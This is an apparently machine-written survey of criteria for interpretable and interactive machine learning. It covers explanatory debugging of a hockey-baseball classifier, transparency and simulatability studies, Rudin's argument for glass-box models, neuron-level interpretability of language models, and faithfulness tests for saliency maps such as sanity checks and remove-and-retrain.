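# Proposed criteria for interpretable and interactive machine-learning systems, and why the field has not agreed on them

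## Interpretable models, interactive models and the loop between user and system

Machine learning is a way of building computer programs from examples instead of hand-written rules. Such programs filter spam, recommend films and estimate a hospital patient's risk of death. Users often cannot tell why a program gave a particular answer, and may have no obvious way to change it. Interpretable machine learning, which overlaps heavily with explainable AI, is the study of how people can understand a model or its outputs. Interactive machine learning is the study of how people can train and correct a model through many short rounds of feedback.

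Researchers in both fields have proposed criteria, meaning properties that a system or an explanation should have so that people can understand and correct the system. Their lists differ, and so do their definitions, even of "interpretability". Sankaran (2024) observes in *Data Science Principles for Interpretable and Explainable AI* that many people agree interpretability matters, but "they just have different ideas about what it looks like".

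Sankaran recounts a medical case that shows why people should be able to both understand a model and correct it. Caruana and colleagues (2015) built a model to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that a hospital could admit high-risk patients and treat the others as outpatients. The model predicted the outcomes of past patients fairly well. But it also predicted a lower risk of death for patients with asthma, because hospitals had historically treated them more aggressively and more of them had survived. Sending asthmatic patients home on that basis would have endangered them. The researchers found the problem by examining how the model used each item of patient data, and because the model was editable, they could remove the asthma link before deployment.

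### A classifier for hockey and baseball messages

A trained model is a function that takes a description of a case and returns a prediction. The items in the description are called features. Training sets the numbers inside the function, usually from examples for which someone has already supplied the right answer, called the label. A model that chooses between categories is called a classifier.

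One small classifier appears repeatedly in this literature. It sorts messages about hockey and baseball into two folders by the words they contain. In *Principles of Explanatory Debugging to Personalize Interactive Machine Learning*, Kulesza, Burnett and colleagues (2015) built it into EluciDebug, a prototype that looks like an email program. They took the messages from 20 Newsgroups, a public collection of online discussion posts. The classifier started with five training messages about each sport, and another 1,185 messages were left unsorted. The researchers chose two sports because words such as "player" and "team" occur in both, which makes the sorting harder.

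The features are words, and the model is a multinomial naive Bayes classifier. It scores each folder $c$ for a message $d$ like this:

$$\Pr(c \mid d) \propto \Pr(c)\prod_n \Pr(w_n \mid c)^{f_n}$$

$\Pr(c)$ is the fraction of training messages that are in folder $c$. $\Pr(w_n \mid c)$ is the fraction of the words in that folder that are word $n$, and $f_n$ is how many times the word occurs in the new message. The program adds a small constant, usually 1, to every word count. Without it, a single word in the new message that never appeared in a folder's training messages would make that folder's score zero. The program predicts the folder with the higher score.

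In the trained model that Kulesza and colleagues illustrate, "canadian" is roughly twice as likely to appear in a hockey message as in a baseball message, and "player" is about equally likely in either. If a message contains each word once and no other words from the model's vocabulary, the words contribute a factor of 2 × 1 in favour of hockey. Each folder holds five messages, so folder size doesn't change the odds, which are two to one for hockey, a probability of about 67%. If the hockey folder had held ten messages and the word frequencies had stayed the same, the odds for the same message would have been four to one, a probability of 80%.

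The prototype explains a prediction with the same two factors. One explanation begins "This message has more important words about Hockey than about Baseball". A word cloud then sizes each word by how much it shifts the odds, with blue for hockey and green for baseball. "Stanley", as in hockey's Stanley Cup, is large and blue. Below the cloud, a bar chart compares the sizes of the two folders. Smith-Renner, Fan and colleagues (2020), in *No Explainability without Accountability*, reused the task with 2,000 emails from the same collection and a simpler explanation that highlights only the three most influential words in each email.

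### Glass-box models and post-hoc explanations

The hockey classifier is a glass-box model, meaning its form is simple enough for a person to read directly. Sankaran's standard example is the sparse linear model, which multiplies a handful of features by fixed weights and adds up the results. A short decision tree, which reaches its prediction through a series of yes-or-no questions, is another. Simple form helps only while the model is small, because a linear model with hundreds of weights is unwieldy and a deep tree takes a long time to follow. For a similar reason, Kulesza and colleagues started their classifier with only ten words.

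Nobody can read a large neural network this way, because each prediction passes through far too many numbers. Researchers therefore use post-hoc explanations, which a separate method produces for a model that already exists. One of the older methods is the partial dependence profile. For a model $\hat f$ and a feature $d$, it is

$$\mathrm{PDP}(x_d)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\hat f\left(x_d,\,x_{i(-d)}\right)$$

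In the hockey case, an analyst would set the count of "canadian" to zero in all $N$ messages, leave every other word alone, and average the model's predictions. Repeating this with a count of one, then two, gives a curve of how the average prediction depends on that word. The calculation needs only inputs and outputs, so it works for any classifier, but the curve shows only how the model behaves on altered messages, not its internal workings. A reader can check an explanation of a glass-box model against the model itself, whereas somebody has to test whether a post-hoc explanation of an opaque model agrees with that model.

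Explanations also differ in scale. A local explanation covers one prediction, such as which words put a message in the hockey folder. A global explanation, such as the partial dependence curve or a full list of the classifier's words and their weights, covers the whole model. Sankaran warns that the distinction can blur in practice, but it matters to anyone who wants to correct the model. A local explanation helps with an error the user has already met. A global one can expose a bad word before it causes any errors, but it takes more reading. In *Leveraging Explanations in Interactive Machine Learning*, a survey of systems that take feedback through explanations, Teso, Stammer and colleagues (2022) found that methods for editing a model tend to use global rules, while methods for teaching a model from scratch tend to use local explanations. Methods for debugging use both.

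### The loop

Suppose the message with "canadian" and "player" is about the Toronto Blue Jays, a Canadian baseball team. The prediction is wrong, and the explanation identifies "canadian" as the cause. The user could move the message to the baseball folder. Smith-Renner and colleagues call this instance-level feedback. It corrects the answer, but the model still has to infer the reason. The baseball folder now holds six training messages and the hockey folder five, and the baseball counts for "canadian" and "player" go up.

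Feature-level feedback corrects the model's reason for a prediction. In EluciDebug, the user finds "canadian" in the model's word list and drags its baseball bar upwards. If she stops when the word is twice as likely in baseball as in hockey, the odds for this message become two to one for baseball and the prediction changes to baseball. The prototype puts a grey background behind every message whose predicted folder has just changed, and uses small arrows to show where its confidence has risen or fallen. Some of the affected messages may be about Canadian hockey teams, and the same change has pushed those towards baseball too.

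In the basic loop of an interactive and interpretable system, the system makes a prediction and shows the reasons for it, the user gives feedback, the system updates the model, and the interface shows what changed. Many real systems lack one or more of these steps. Dudley and Kristensson (2018), in *A Review of User Interface Design for Interactive Machine Learning*, define interactive machine learning without mentioning explanations, as a process in which a user builds and refines a model through repeated cycles of input and review.

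Interactive machine learning differs from ordinary model-building mostly in the size and speed of its steps. *Power to the People* (Amershi, Cakmak and colleagues, 2014) describes the updates as rapid, focused and incremental, meaning that the model changes at once, in one particular respect, and by a small amount. The paper contrasts this with a project in which machine-learning specialists grouped protein structures for a team of biochemists. The biochemists would object that two proteins did not belong together, or that a group was too small, and the specialists would adjust the parameters and bring new groups to the next meeting. Frustrated by this process, the specialists developed algorithms that let people try many alternative groupings in one sitting.

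Interactive machine learning also differs from active learning, in which the algorithm picks the examples that a person labels. An interactive system may suggest examples, but Dudley and Kristensson treat the user as the main driver of the process. The user also learns during the process. Amershi and colleagues describe a professional cellist who was training a program to recognise her bowing gestures and discovered from its outputs that her articulation was less precise than she had believed.

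Dudley and Kristensson divide the interface for all this into four elements:

- Sample review presents individual outputs for checking. In the hockey example this is the list of messages with their predicted folders, plus the explanation beside an open message.
- Feedback assignment takes the user's input, here the folder move and the word bars.
- Model inspection gives a view of the whole model, such as the complete word list or the number of correctly sorted messages in each folder.
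- Task overview covers the state of the job, including whether further corrections are worth the effort.

The elements can share a screen, and some systems omit one or two of them. Experimental systems usually omit task overview, because the experimenter has already fixed the time or the data. Kulesza and colleagues, for instance, gave their participants 30 minutes. In *Opening the black-box*, a short review of both fields, Peña and Guerra-Gomez found no relevant work on task overview. Dudley and Kristensson still keep it separate from model inspection, because they argue that a user who watches only the accuracy figure is likely to overfit, tuning the model to the examples at hand at the expense of new ones.

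### How the two fields grew apart

*Interactive Machine Learning* (Fails and Olsen, 2003) introduced the term to research on human-computer interaction. Its tool, Crayons, let people with no machine-learning background train a program to pick out parts of an image, such as skin, by painting on it. In one example, the user paints a few strokes on a hand and on the background, and the first classifier labels too much of the picture as background. The user then paints over the missed skin, and the second classifier finds most of the hand but also labels some of the background as skin. A further correction largely fixes that.

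The design reversed the usual priorities of the time. In Fails and Olsen's view, classical machine learning assumed a few carefully chosen features, limited training data and training time that could run to a few days. Crayons had more than 150 features for every pixel, gathered around 100,000 training examples from brushstrokes, and had to train quickly enough to keep the user engaged. In a talk also titled *Interactive Machine Learning*, Olsen put a full round of annotation, training and feedback at 4 to 5 seconds on many problems. The algorithm chose which features to use, and Fails and Olsen wanted to insulate users from having to know what those features were, so the model was opaque by design.

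Much of the work that followed kept to this pattern. Kulesza and colleagues write that users could give the system different examples but could not see why its outputs changed. Exceptions included systems that displayed the weights behind a prediction and let users adjust them. By 2014 Amershi and colleagues had collected a fair amount of evidence that people wanted to give more than labels. In one study they cite, Stumpf and colleagues (2007) showed people paper mock-ups of an email classifier's explanations and invited any corrections they liked. The roughly 500 responses included suggestions for new features and changes to how much a feature should count. In another study, a robot annoyed its human teachers by repeatedly asking for labels, and some of them lost track of what they were teaching.

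Explanation research let people inspect a model's reasoning but gave them no control over the system, leaving them, in the words of Teso and colleagues, as "passive observers". Teso and colleagues say that explanation research and interactive machine learning traditionally developed separately, and they think both suffered for it. A user of an interactive system like Crayons can see the effect of each correction but has to guess the model's logic from its behaviour, which makes it hard to know in advance what feedback would help.

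A system can therefore be interactive without being interpretable, as Peña and Guerra-Gomez point out. Crayons is one example. A decision tree printed in a clinic's handbook would be interpretable but not interactive, since readers could trace the tree but not change it. Smith-Renner and colleagues varied the two properties separately in an experiment. They showed the hockey classifier with or without explanations, and combined each version with no feedback, instance-level feedback or feature-level feedback, for six conditions.

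Attempts to join the fields are now called explanatory interactive learning, in which the user corrects the model's explanation as well as its label. This approach has not become the norm. In *Explanatory Interactive Machine Learning for Bias Mitigation in Visual Gender Classification*, Satriani, Slijepčević and colleagues (2026) still describe current explanation methods as offering mainly one-way transparency, with very limited means for users to give the model feedback.

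### Where the criteria sit on the loop

The main criteria apply at different points of the loop. Transparency, faithfulness and consistency concern what the system shows. For the Blue Jays message, the explanation is transparent if the user can get from the words and folder sizes to the figure of 67%, faithful if they actually produced that figure, and consistent if a nearly identical message would receive a similar explanation. Responsiveness concerns what the system does with feedback. When the user raises the baseball bar for "canadian", it covers whether the predictions they meant to change do change, and what happens to the hockey messages from Canada.

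Trust belongs to the user, and it can change while the system stays the same. In *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust*, Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2026) had people review a simulated program that drew boxes around objects in photographs. Its accuracy never changed, yet participants in every condition thought it was getting worse. When the researchers used the same design for sorting texts by topic, with participants giving feedback by choosing the most relevant words, participants thought the system was improving, although its accuracy was again constant.

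## Transparency: whether a person can follow the model

People who call a model transparent may mean any of three things. Lipton (2016) separated these meanings in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* after finding that papers often called a model interpretable without saying in what sense.

Simulatability means that a person can work through the whole model in reasonable time, using the input and the parameters to do every calculation that leads to the prediction. Decomposability means that each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive meaning, as when a node in a decision tree stands for "all patients with diastolic blood pressure over 150". Algorithmic transparency concerns training. For example, mathematicians can prove that training a linear model will arrive at a single solution, even on unseen data. When Lipton wrote, there was no similar guarantee for deep neural networks,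 although they worked well in practice.

A model can have one of these properties without the others. Suppose a bank removes the feature names from a short linear model before giving it to a clerk. The clerk can still calculate the model's output by hand, so the model is simulatable, but she doesn't know what "feature 3" stands for, so it isn't decomposable. Lipton describes a similar trade-off between linear models and deep networks. Networks usually take raw or lightly processed inputs, which people can recognise. A linear model often needs heavily engineered features to match their accuracy, so it keeps its algorithmic transparency but loses decomposability. Lipton adds that humans have none of the three kinds of transparency.

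Parts of a model that look intuitive can also mislead. In a linear model of flu risk, the weight on vaccination might be positive or negative, depending on whether the model also includes indicators of old age, infancy or weak immunity. Someone who read only that weight would find it equally clear either way.

Later papers have kept Lipton's terms but changed their meanings. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019) treats the three senses as nested levels, so that every simulatable model is also decomposable and algorithmically transparent. The clerk's model is a counterexample under Lipton's definitions. Both *Principles and Practice of Explainable Machine Learning* (2020) and *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) use algorithmic transparency to describe how a model gets from input to output instead of how it is trained. The 2026 definition requires the mathematics of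 that process to be fully open to scrutiny. Read literally, the definition would count any neural network with public weights as algorithmically transparent.

### Counting parts and testing people

Sankaran pairs simulatability with parsimony, which means that a model has few relevant components and that each comes with a simple story. Parsimony is easier to measure because it needs no test subjects. An analyst counts the nonzero coefficients of a linear model or the leaves of a decision tree. A designer can also build parsimony in during training. For linear models the usual method is the lasso, which chooses the coefficients $\beta$ by solving

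$$\hat\beta=\arg\min_{\beta}\;\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathrm{loss}(y_i,x_i,\beta)+\lambda\sum_{d}|\beta_d|$$

The first term measures how badly the model fits the $N$ training examples. The second penalizes each coefficient in proportion to its size, which pushes many of them to exactly zero. A larger $\lambda$ gives a simpler but less flexible model.

A model of apartment prices shows how much the count matters. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, trained it on sales from the Upper West Side of New York City. It starts from a fixed constant and adds $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot. If the model prices a one-bathroom apartment of 700 square feet at $800,000, anyone can work out its price for one with two bathrooms and 1,000 square feet:

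$$800{,}000 + (1\times 350{,}000) + (300\times 1{,}000) = 1{,}450{,}000$$

Calculating a price with the two-feature model takes a few seconds. The researchers also built a version with eight features. It keeps the same constant and two coefficients and adds six more, for features such as the maintenance fee and the distance from the subway, so each price takes eight multiplications and eight additions. This model also subtracts money for each additional room, which is puzzling. The subtraction corrects for the overlap between total rooms and bedrooms.

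If the model had 200 features, a person spending ten seconds on each would need more than half an hour to work through a single prediction. The model's form would be the same, its training would be just as well understood, and every coefficient might still have a clear meaning, but nobody could hold the whole model in mind. This is why Lipton denies that linear models, rule lists and decision trees are intrinsically interpretable. A compact neural network could be more transparent than a very large model of any of these types.

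Whether to count the size of the whole model or the steps in a single prediction depends on the task, and Lipton suggests dividing simulatability along the same lines. A decision tree with ten levels of yes-or-no questions can have 1,024 leaves, but each prediction takes only ten answers. A doctor checking one patient's score needs only those ten answers, while an auditor looking for a bad rule anywhere in the tree may have to read all 1,024 paths.

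Counts are a proxy for what a person can do, so some researchers test people directly. They show someone a model and an input, ask what the model will predict, and record the error and sometimes the time. *Learning a Formula of Interpretability to Learn Interpretable Formulas* (2020) notes that no specific protocol exists for this. Its survey measured how often people picked a mathematical formula's correct output from several options. To test decomposability, it asked how a formula would behave as one variable moved through a range. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues instead measured the difference in dollars between a person's guess and the model's prediction, and neither score can be converted into the other.

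Sankaran also notes that simulatability alone accounts for neither the user's effort nor the model's accuracy. A model that priced every apartment at $1 million would get a perfect simulatability score.

### What people did with a visible model

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues built their apartment models to find out whether transparency helps the people who use a model's predictions. In their view, nobody can manipulate or measure interpretability directly, but a designer can change the number of features or reveal the coefficients, and an experimenter can measure what people can do as a result. They registered their hypotheses in advance and ran four experiments with 3,800 people in the United States, recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks.

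The first experiment had 1,250 participants, who all saw the same apartments and the same eight facts about each. Four groups also had a model, which used either two or eight features and had its coefficients either visible or hidden. A fifth group had no model. The two-feature and eight-feature models gave the same rounded prediction for nearly every apartment, so the groups with a model differed almost entirely in how the researchers presented it. After ten practice apartments, participants with a model saw twelve new ones. For each, they guessed the model's prediction, saw the actual prediction, and then gave their own estimate of the selling price.

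The last two apartments were odd. The researchers invented Apartment 12, which had one bedroom and three bathrooms in 726 square feet, to exploit the coefficient of $350,000 per bathroom. The two-feature model prices it $700,000 above a one-bathroom apartment of the same size because the model ignores the ratio of bathrooms to bedrooms.

People who saw the two-feature model's coefficients were the best at guessing its predictions. Those who saw all eight coefficients of the larger model were the worst, behind even the groups who saw none. On the ten ordinary apartments, however, people who could see the two-feature model's coefficients followed its predictions no more closely than people with a hidden eight-feature model followed theirs. Participants would on average have done better to copy the model's price than to adjust it. The model overpriced apartment 12, so participants needed to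 overrule it, but those who could see coefficients stayed closer to its price than those who couldn't.

A second experiment, with 750 new participants and prices scaled down to typical US levels, gave much the same results. In the third, 1,000 people estimated every apartment's price before they saw the model, so the researchers could measure how far each person moved towards the model's price. Someone who starts at $1 million, sees a prediction of $1.4 million and settles on $1.2 million has moved half the distance. The visible two-feature model and the hidden eight-feature model again influenced people's estimates about equally. But people who saw coefficients were no longer worse at correcting the model's mistakes.

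People who first looked at an apartment without distraction may have already noticed its strange number of bathrooms. The fourth experiment tested this idea on 800 people, all with the two-feature model. Half saw a warning that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Visible coefficients again made people worse at correcting the model when they saw no warning, but the researchers found no significant difference among those who were warned.

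Information overload could explain these results, at least for lay people doing a short online task with one kind of model. Transparency was still useful to the researchers, who found the model's weakness by reading its coefficients and so knew to invent a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms. A developer looking for faults has more use for the coefficients than someone pricing a dozen apartments in a row.

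In *A qualitative field study on explainable AI for lay users*, McAreavey, Liu and colleagues (2024) gave people much longer with an even simpler model. They installed smart radiator valves for 18 people in ten households in London and south-west England for a seven-week study. The heating app, Squid, learned from each user's manual adjustments how warm they wanted a room at different energy prices. Its model was a straight line with two parameters: the temperature the user would choose if energy were free, and how much that temperature should fall for each unit increase in price. The defaults were 22 degrees and 0.245, so at a price of 10 the app would aim for 22 − 2.45 = 19.55 degrees. Users could look at charts of the model and of how their own adjustments had changed it. The researchers also staged attacks, adding false training data or tampering with the prices, to see whether the charts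 would help people work out what had gone wrong.

Participants made only limited use of these features, though some used them to diagnose faults. Users seem to have understood the learning feature better than people in earlier studies had. A qualitative study of 18 people can't establish how common any of this would be, but it does show that a simple form doesn't guarantee that people will understand a model. Squid's line moved with each adjustment and had a margin of uncertainty, and McAreavey and colleagues say it is far from clear how to convey either to people who don't know the mathematics. They therefore distinguish between a model that is interpretable in form and one that its users understand.

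### Rudin's case for glass-box models

The leading argument for glass-box models relies more on people being able to find errors than on users following advice well. Rudin, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretable Machine Learning*, want developers facing high-stakes decisions to look for an interpretable model before they try to explain an opaque one. A post-hoc explanation may misdescribe the model, a problem that tests of faithfulness address, and may give an opaque model undeserved authority.

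Rudin and colleagues' main example is COMPAS, a proprietary program that predicts whether defendants and prisoners will reoffend. It influences bail, sentencing and parole decisions across the United States. It can require over 130 inputs, and typing errors in them have affected outcomes. Outsiders cannot inspect the formula. The news organisation ProPublica studied an approximation of COMPAS and found that race was important in the approximation. Rudin and colleagues say ProPublica was wrong to conclude that race was also important in COMPAS itself. They add that COMPAS appears to be no more accurate than a very small decision tree with a couple of variables.

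Rudin and colleagues argue that there is no scientific evidence of a general trade-off between simplicity and accuracy, though many people assume one. When the data form a table of meaningful features, such as age and number of past strokes, most methods reach similar accuracy. There may also be many different models that fit the data about equally well, and the more there are, the more likely it is that one of them is readable. Rudin and colleagues accept that extremely small models nearly always lose some accuracy. But they judge the whole process of building a model, in which a readable model exposes problems in the data, such as the asthma link in the pneumonia model, that developers can then fix.

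They acknowledge limits to their claim. They think interpretability is probably unnecessary for low-stakes uses such as advertising, or where a person can check and change the result afterwards. They also don't promise that people will trust readable models, because a person who can read a model may find good reasons to distrust it.

The argument is strongest for data in tables. Rudin and colleagues grant that neural networks have the advantage with raw data such as images, sound and text, where a single pixel or word is of little use alone. For these data they recommend networks with interpretable components, and their examples of such networks that keep full accuracy come from computer vision. Language models are a harder case because no familiar glass-box model, such as a short decision tree or sparse linear model, can hold a conversation or write software.

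Barbiero, De Felice and colleagues (2026), in *The Standard Interpretable Model*, blame this gap on the way people design models. They try to turn "interpretable" into formal conditions that a designer can measure or build in, starting from a description of the user. Their worked-out case is a user with a fixed vocabulary of concepts and limited time, for whom they set three conditions:

- Each concept must work the same way in the model as it does for the user. If enlarging an apple makes it bigger in the user's eyes, it must also raise the model's score for size.
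- The concepts must fix the output. If the model classifies something as an apple because it is small and round, a change of background must not change the answer.
- The model may combine concepts only in ways the user can reason about. A rule with a thousand conditions fails, however clear each condition is.

The requirement of shared concepts is close to Lipton's decomposability, and the limit on combining them is close to simulatability. Barbiero and colleagues express each condition as a quantity that measures how badly a model violates it. A developer can add that quantity to the training objective, which encourages the model to meet the condition, or design the network so that no input can violate the condition. Language models they built this way matched the performance of equivalent opaque models.

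That is a serious answer to the claim that language models have to be opaque. But it doesn't settle what counts as understandable, because someone still has to decide which concepts the user knows and how many she can combine. Lipton left the same question open by using the word "reasonable".

### Whether single neurons are readable parts

Most language models in use were not designed to be readable, and they are far too large for anyone to simulate by hand. Decomposability is a more realistic aim. The obvious parts to examine are the neurons. Each neuron computes a single number, called its activation, which affects what later layers compute.

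For several years the prevailing view was that individual neurons are poor units for interpreting a network. Researchers had found a neuron in InceptionV1, an early image network, that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with too few neurons for its concepts uses the same neurons for unrelated ones. Much of the field turned to training a second model, such as a sparse autoencoder, to separate the concepts.

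In October 2026, Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers had misread this evidence. Cammarata works at the interpretability company Goodfire and helped produce some of the original findings. The cat-and-car neuron was responding to a V shape that cats and cars share, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review. Cammarata estimates that in the language model Qwen3-32B, roughly 90% of neuron "poles" have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% remain unexplained.

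A pole is one sign of a neuron's activation, positive or negative. *GLUScope* (Gerstner and Schütze, 2026) explains that neurons in recent language models combine two signals that can each be positive or negative, and that the four combinations sometimes do quite different things. This is a good reason to read the signs separately. But counting by pole also makes the result look better, because a neuron with unrelated functions at its two poles counts as two parts with one function each instead of one mixed part.

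The estimate differs greatly from earlier ones. A 2023 project that Cammarata started at OpenAI found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its loosest measure. Cammarata attributes the change to better tools and newer models, but some of it may depend on what counts as one job. One neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" during training, and then "do it yourself". Cammarata counts this as a single job with offshoots, and acknowledges that the percentages depend on the thresholds for weak activations and for what counts as "one thing".

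*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a companion paper co-authored by Cammarata, tests written descriptions of neurons. AI agents studied neurons in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and described each in words. Using only a neuron's description, a judge model could distinguish passages that made the neuron fire from random text with 95% accuracy. In a harder test, the researchers switched a neuron off and substituted activations simulated from its description. For strong activations, this repaired 73% of the repairable damage. However, they still found some neurons with several unrelated roles.

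In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (published by Anthropic, November 2026), Shone and Dunlap looked at what a neuron adds to a model's output as well as what makes it fire. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is active for two unrelated questions, one about password-cracking software and one about the Gospels. In both cases it contributes "John", once for the program John the Ripper and once for the author of the fourth Gospel. Neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or less of the cases they sampled. Because that figure counts cases and Cammarata's counts poles, neither directly confirms the other. Shone and Dunlap also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, although those neurons generally represent related concepts.

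*Media Monitor* gives the views of two of the sceptics who doubt that readable neurons amount to an understanding of the network. Chris Potts of Stanford University considers Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch and thinks it makes none of the underlying problems easier. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that people understand less than 0.01% of how a leading model works. Hilton's and Cammarata's figures could both be right, because a person can know what most parts of a network respond to without knowing how those parts produce an answer together.

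The number of parts involved is still large. Tigges and colleagues switched off all but the strongest 7.8% of neuron activations, and the model's loss, a measure of its prediction error, rose by only 2.9%. That leaves 320 neurons in each layer for every token (a word or piece of a word). *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) applied the same limit on added loss to 23 open models. From the smallest to the largest Gemma 3 model, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, but the number needed per token rose about twentyfold. Even if every neuron had an accurate label, the largest model would take far more work to follow than the smallest.

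Reading a few neurons may be enough for some jobs. Arora, Wu and colleagues found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that neurons are as sparse as the features from a sparse autoencoder, which weakens one reason for training an autoencoder. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) selected neurons by what makes them fire and what they contribute, then used them to detect harmful text. The neurons generally did better than keyword search but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They also helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in models that had undergone further training.

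## Faithfulness and completeness: whether an explanation matches the model

Anyone who can't read a model directly has to rely on an explanation of it, which may be wrong or leave too much out. *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (Nauta, Trienes and colleagues, 2022), a review of how researchers evaluate explanations, describes a faithful explanation as "nothing but the truth" about the model and a complete one as "the whole truth". The review calls faithfulness "correctness", while Kulesza and colleagues call it "soundness".

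Suppose an explanation of a hockey prediction lists the word "Stanley" with its true weight but omits the other forty words in the message. It is faithful but far from complete. An explanation that highlights all the words equally leaves nothing out, but it is unfaithful because the words did not affect the prediction equally. In *Position*, Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) consider faithfulness necessary in most cases but insufficient, since a correct explanation can be too coarse to teach anyone much.

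Completeness can concern a model's outputs or its internal workings. A decision tree that imitates a neural network may reproduce nearly all of its predictions, making it what Nauta and colleagues call output-complete. It may still show nothing about the network's calculations, so it isn't reasoning-complete. Researchers often report how frequently the tree and the network agree, which they call "fidelity", and some present it as evidence of faithfulness. Nauta and colleagues reject that inference because two models can reach the same answers through different calculations. Rudin and colleagues objected to ProPublica's study of COMPAS on similar grounds.

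### Convincing explanations can be wrong

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, separate faithfulness from plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people. They think the worst case may be an explanation that is plausible but unfaithful. Their example is a judge who reads a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a persuasive explanation, and wrongly believes that the explanation describes the model's reasoning.

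An explanation can also be implausible but faithful to the model. "Asthma lowers this patient's risk of dying" was one such explanation of the pneumonia model, and the researchers needed to see it. A reviewer who scored explanations by how sensible they looked would have given it a low score.

People therefore can't test faithfulness by looking at an explanation. As Jacovi and Goldberg point out, anyone who already knew how the model reasoned would not need the explanation. Experimenters can't infer faithfulness from users' performance either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when its prediction is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the nicer-looking explanations and make better decisions, although the highlights had nothing to do with the model's reasoning. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their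 Social Attribution* (2020) goes further and treats the pursuit of plausibility in AI explanations as an ethical issue.

Jacovi and Goldberg apply the same standard to models that their designers call inherently interpretable. Language networks, for example, have attention weights, which control how much each word influences the processing of the others. Researchers treated these weights as a built-in explanation until later experiments cast doubt on that interpretation. This concern matters little for a short decision tree, because the tree is its own explanation. It matters more for the image networks with interpretable components that Rudin and colleagues recommend, because somebody has to check that the components' labels are accurate.

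Most tests of faithfulness avoid human judgement by changing the model or its input and observing what happens. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) requires, at minimum, that any such test be able to refute the explanation.

### Randomising the model's weights

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) tested explanations of image classifiers. A saliency map is a feature attribution for an image, with brighter pixels where the method finds more influence on the prediction. The researchers made a map for a trained network, replaced the network's weights with random numbers, and made a second map. If the two maps look alike, the method can't be responding to anything the network learned.

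They randomised the weights one layer after another, starting at the output, and tried several methods:

- The plain gradient measures how much the output would change if each pixel changed slightly. Its maps changed substantially, so it passed.
- GradCAM, which works from a late layer of the network, also passed.
- Guided Backpropagation, a variant of the gradient that discards negative values on the way back through the network, failed. Its maps stayed almost the same even when every weight was random. So did those of Guided GradCAM, which combines it with GradCAM.

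The failing maps closely resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple filter that uses no trained model. These methods could seem convincing because a crisp outline of a bird looks like a good reason for the answer "bird".

Integrated Gradients, which adds up gradients along a path from a blank image to the real one, gave a less clear result. After the researchers randomised several layers, a viewer could still make out the bird in its maps. But the signs of the scores, which separate evidence for the prediction from evidence against it, were scrambled almost at once. The measured similarity therefore stayed high when the researchers ignored the signs and fell to zero when they included them.

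In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the training labels and trained a network to memorise them, so it can't have learned any real relation between pictures and labels. Guided Backpropagation still marked most of a handwritten digit as relevant. Adebayo and colleagues compare this to assigning diagnoses to CT scans at random, and argue that if the explanation stays the same, it never explained how the scan relates to the diagnosis.

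Passing the weight test shows only that the explanation depends on the weights in some way. A method that turned the weights into meaningless noise would also pass, which is why Nauta and colleagues call the test necessary but not sufficient. Failing the test can also be misleading. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) repeated the comparison on pictures built to contain several objects, only one of which determines the label. Guided Backpropagation passed this version, highlighting the right object for the trained network and producing a visibly different map for a random one. The original failure may be partly due to the use of ordinary photographs, in which the main object is highlighted regardless of what the network has learned.

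### Deleting features, then retraining

In another family of tests, the tester deletes the input features that the explanation ranks highest and measures how far the prediction score falls. If the ranking is right, the score should fall more steeply than after random deletions. The test assumes that the score falls because information was removed, but it may also fall because an image with patches greyed out is unlike the images the network was trained on.

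Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, measured how much accuracy a network loses because altered images differ from its training data. Their network classified 76.68% of ordinary ImageNet photographs correctly, but only 0.5% after they replaced a random 90% of the pixels with a constant colour. A new network trained on photographs altered in the same way reached 63.53%. Most of the useful information was therefore still in the photographs, and the first network had failed largely because they were unlike those it was trained on.

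Their remedy is remove-and-retrain, or ROAR. For each explanation method, the tester ranks the pixels in every training and test image, blanks out the top 10%, and trains a network from scratch on the altered images. The tester then repeats this for larger shares, up to 90%. A good ranking should make accuracy drop faster than a random one. Hooker and colleagues compared 18 methods and variants on three image collections, training five networks for each condition. Plain gradients, Guided Backpropagation and Integrated Gradients did no better than random rankings. SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, which combine maps from 15 noisy copies of the same image, did much better. Simply averaging the noisy maps gave worse results than using a single map.

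Retraining fixes one problem but creates another, because the tester is now measuring a different network from the one being explained. Suppose the hockey classifier relies on "Stanley", and a tester deletes that word everywhere and retrains. The new classifier may learn to use "puck" and do just as well. "Stanley" would then score as unimportant, although the original classifier depended on it. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that redundant features can go undetected until the tester has removed all of them, and they recommend looking for sudden drops in accuracy as the deletions increase. They argue that a drop in accuracy is still good evidence that the deleted pixels mattered to the original network.

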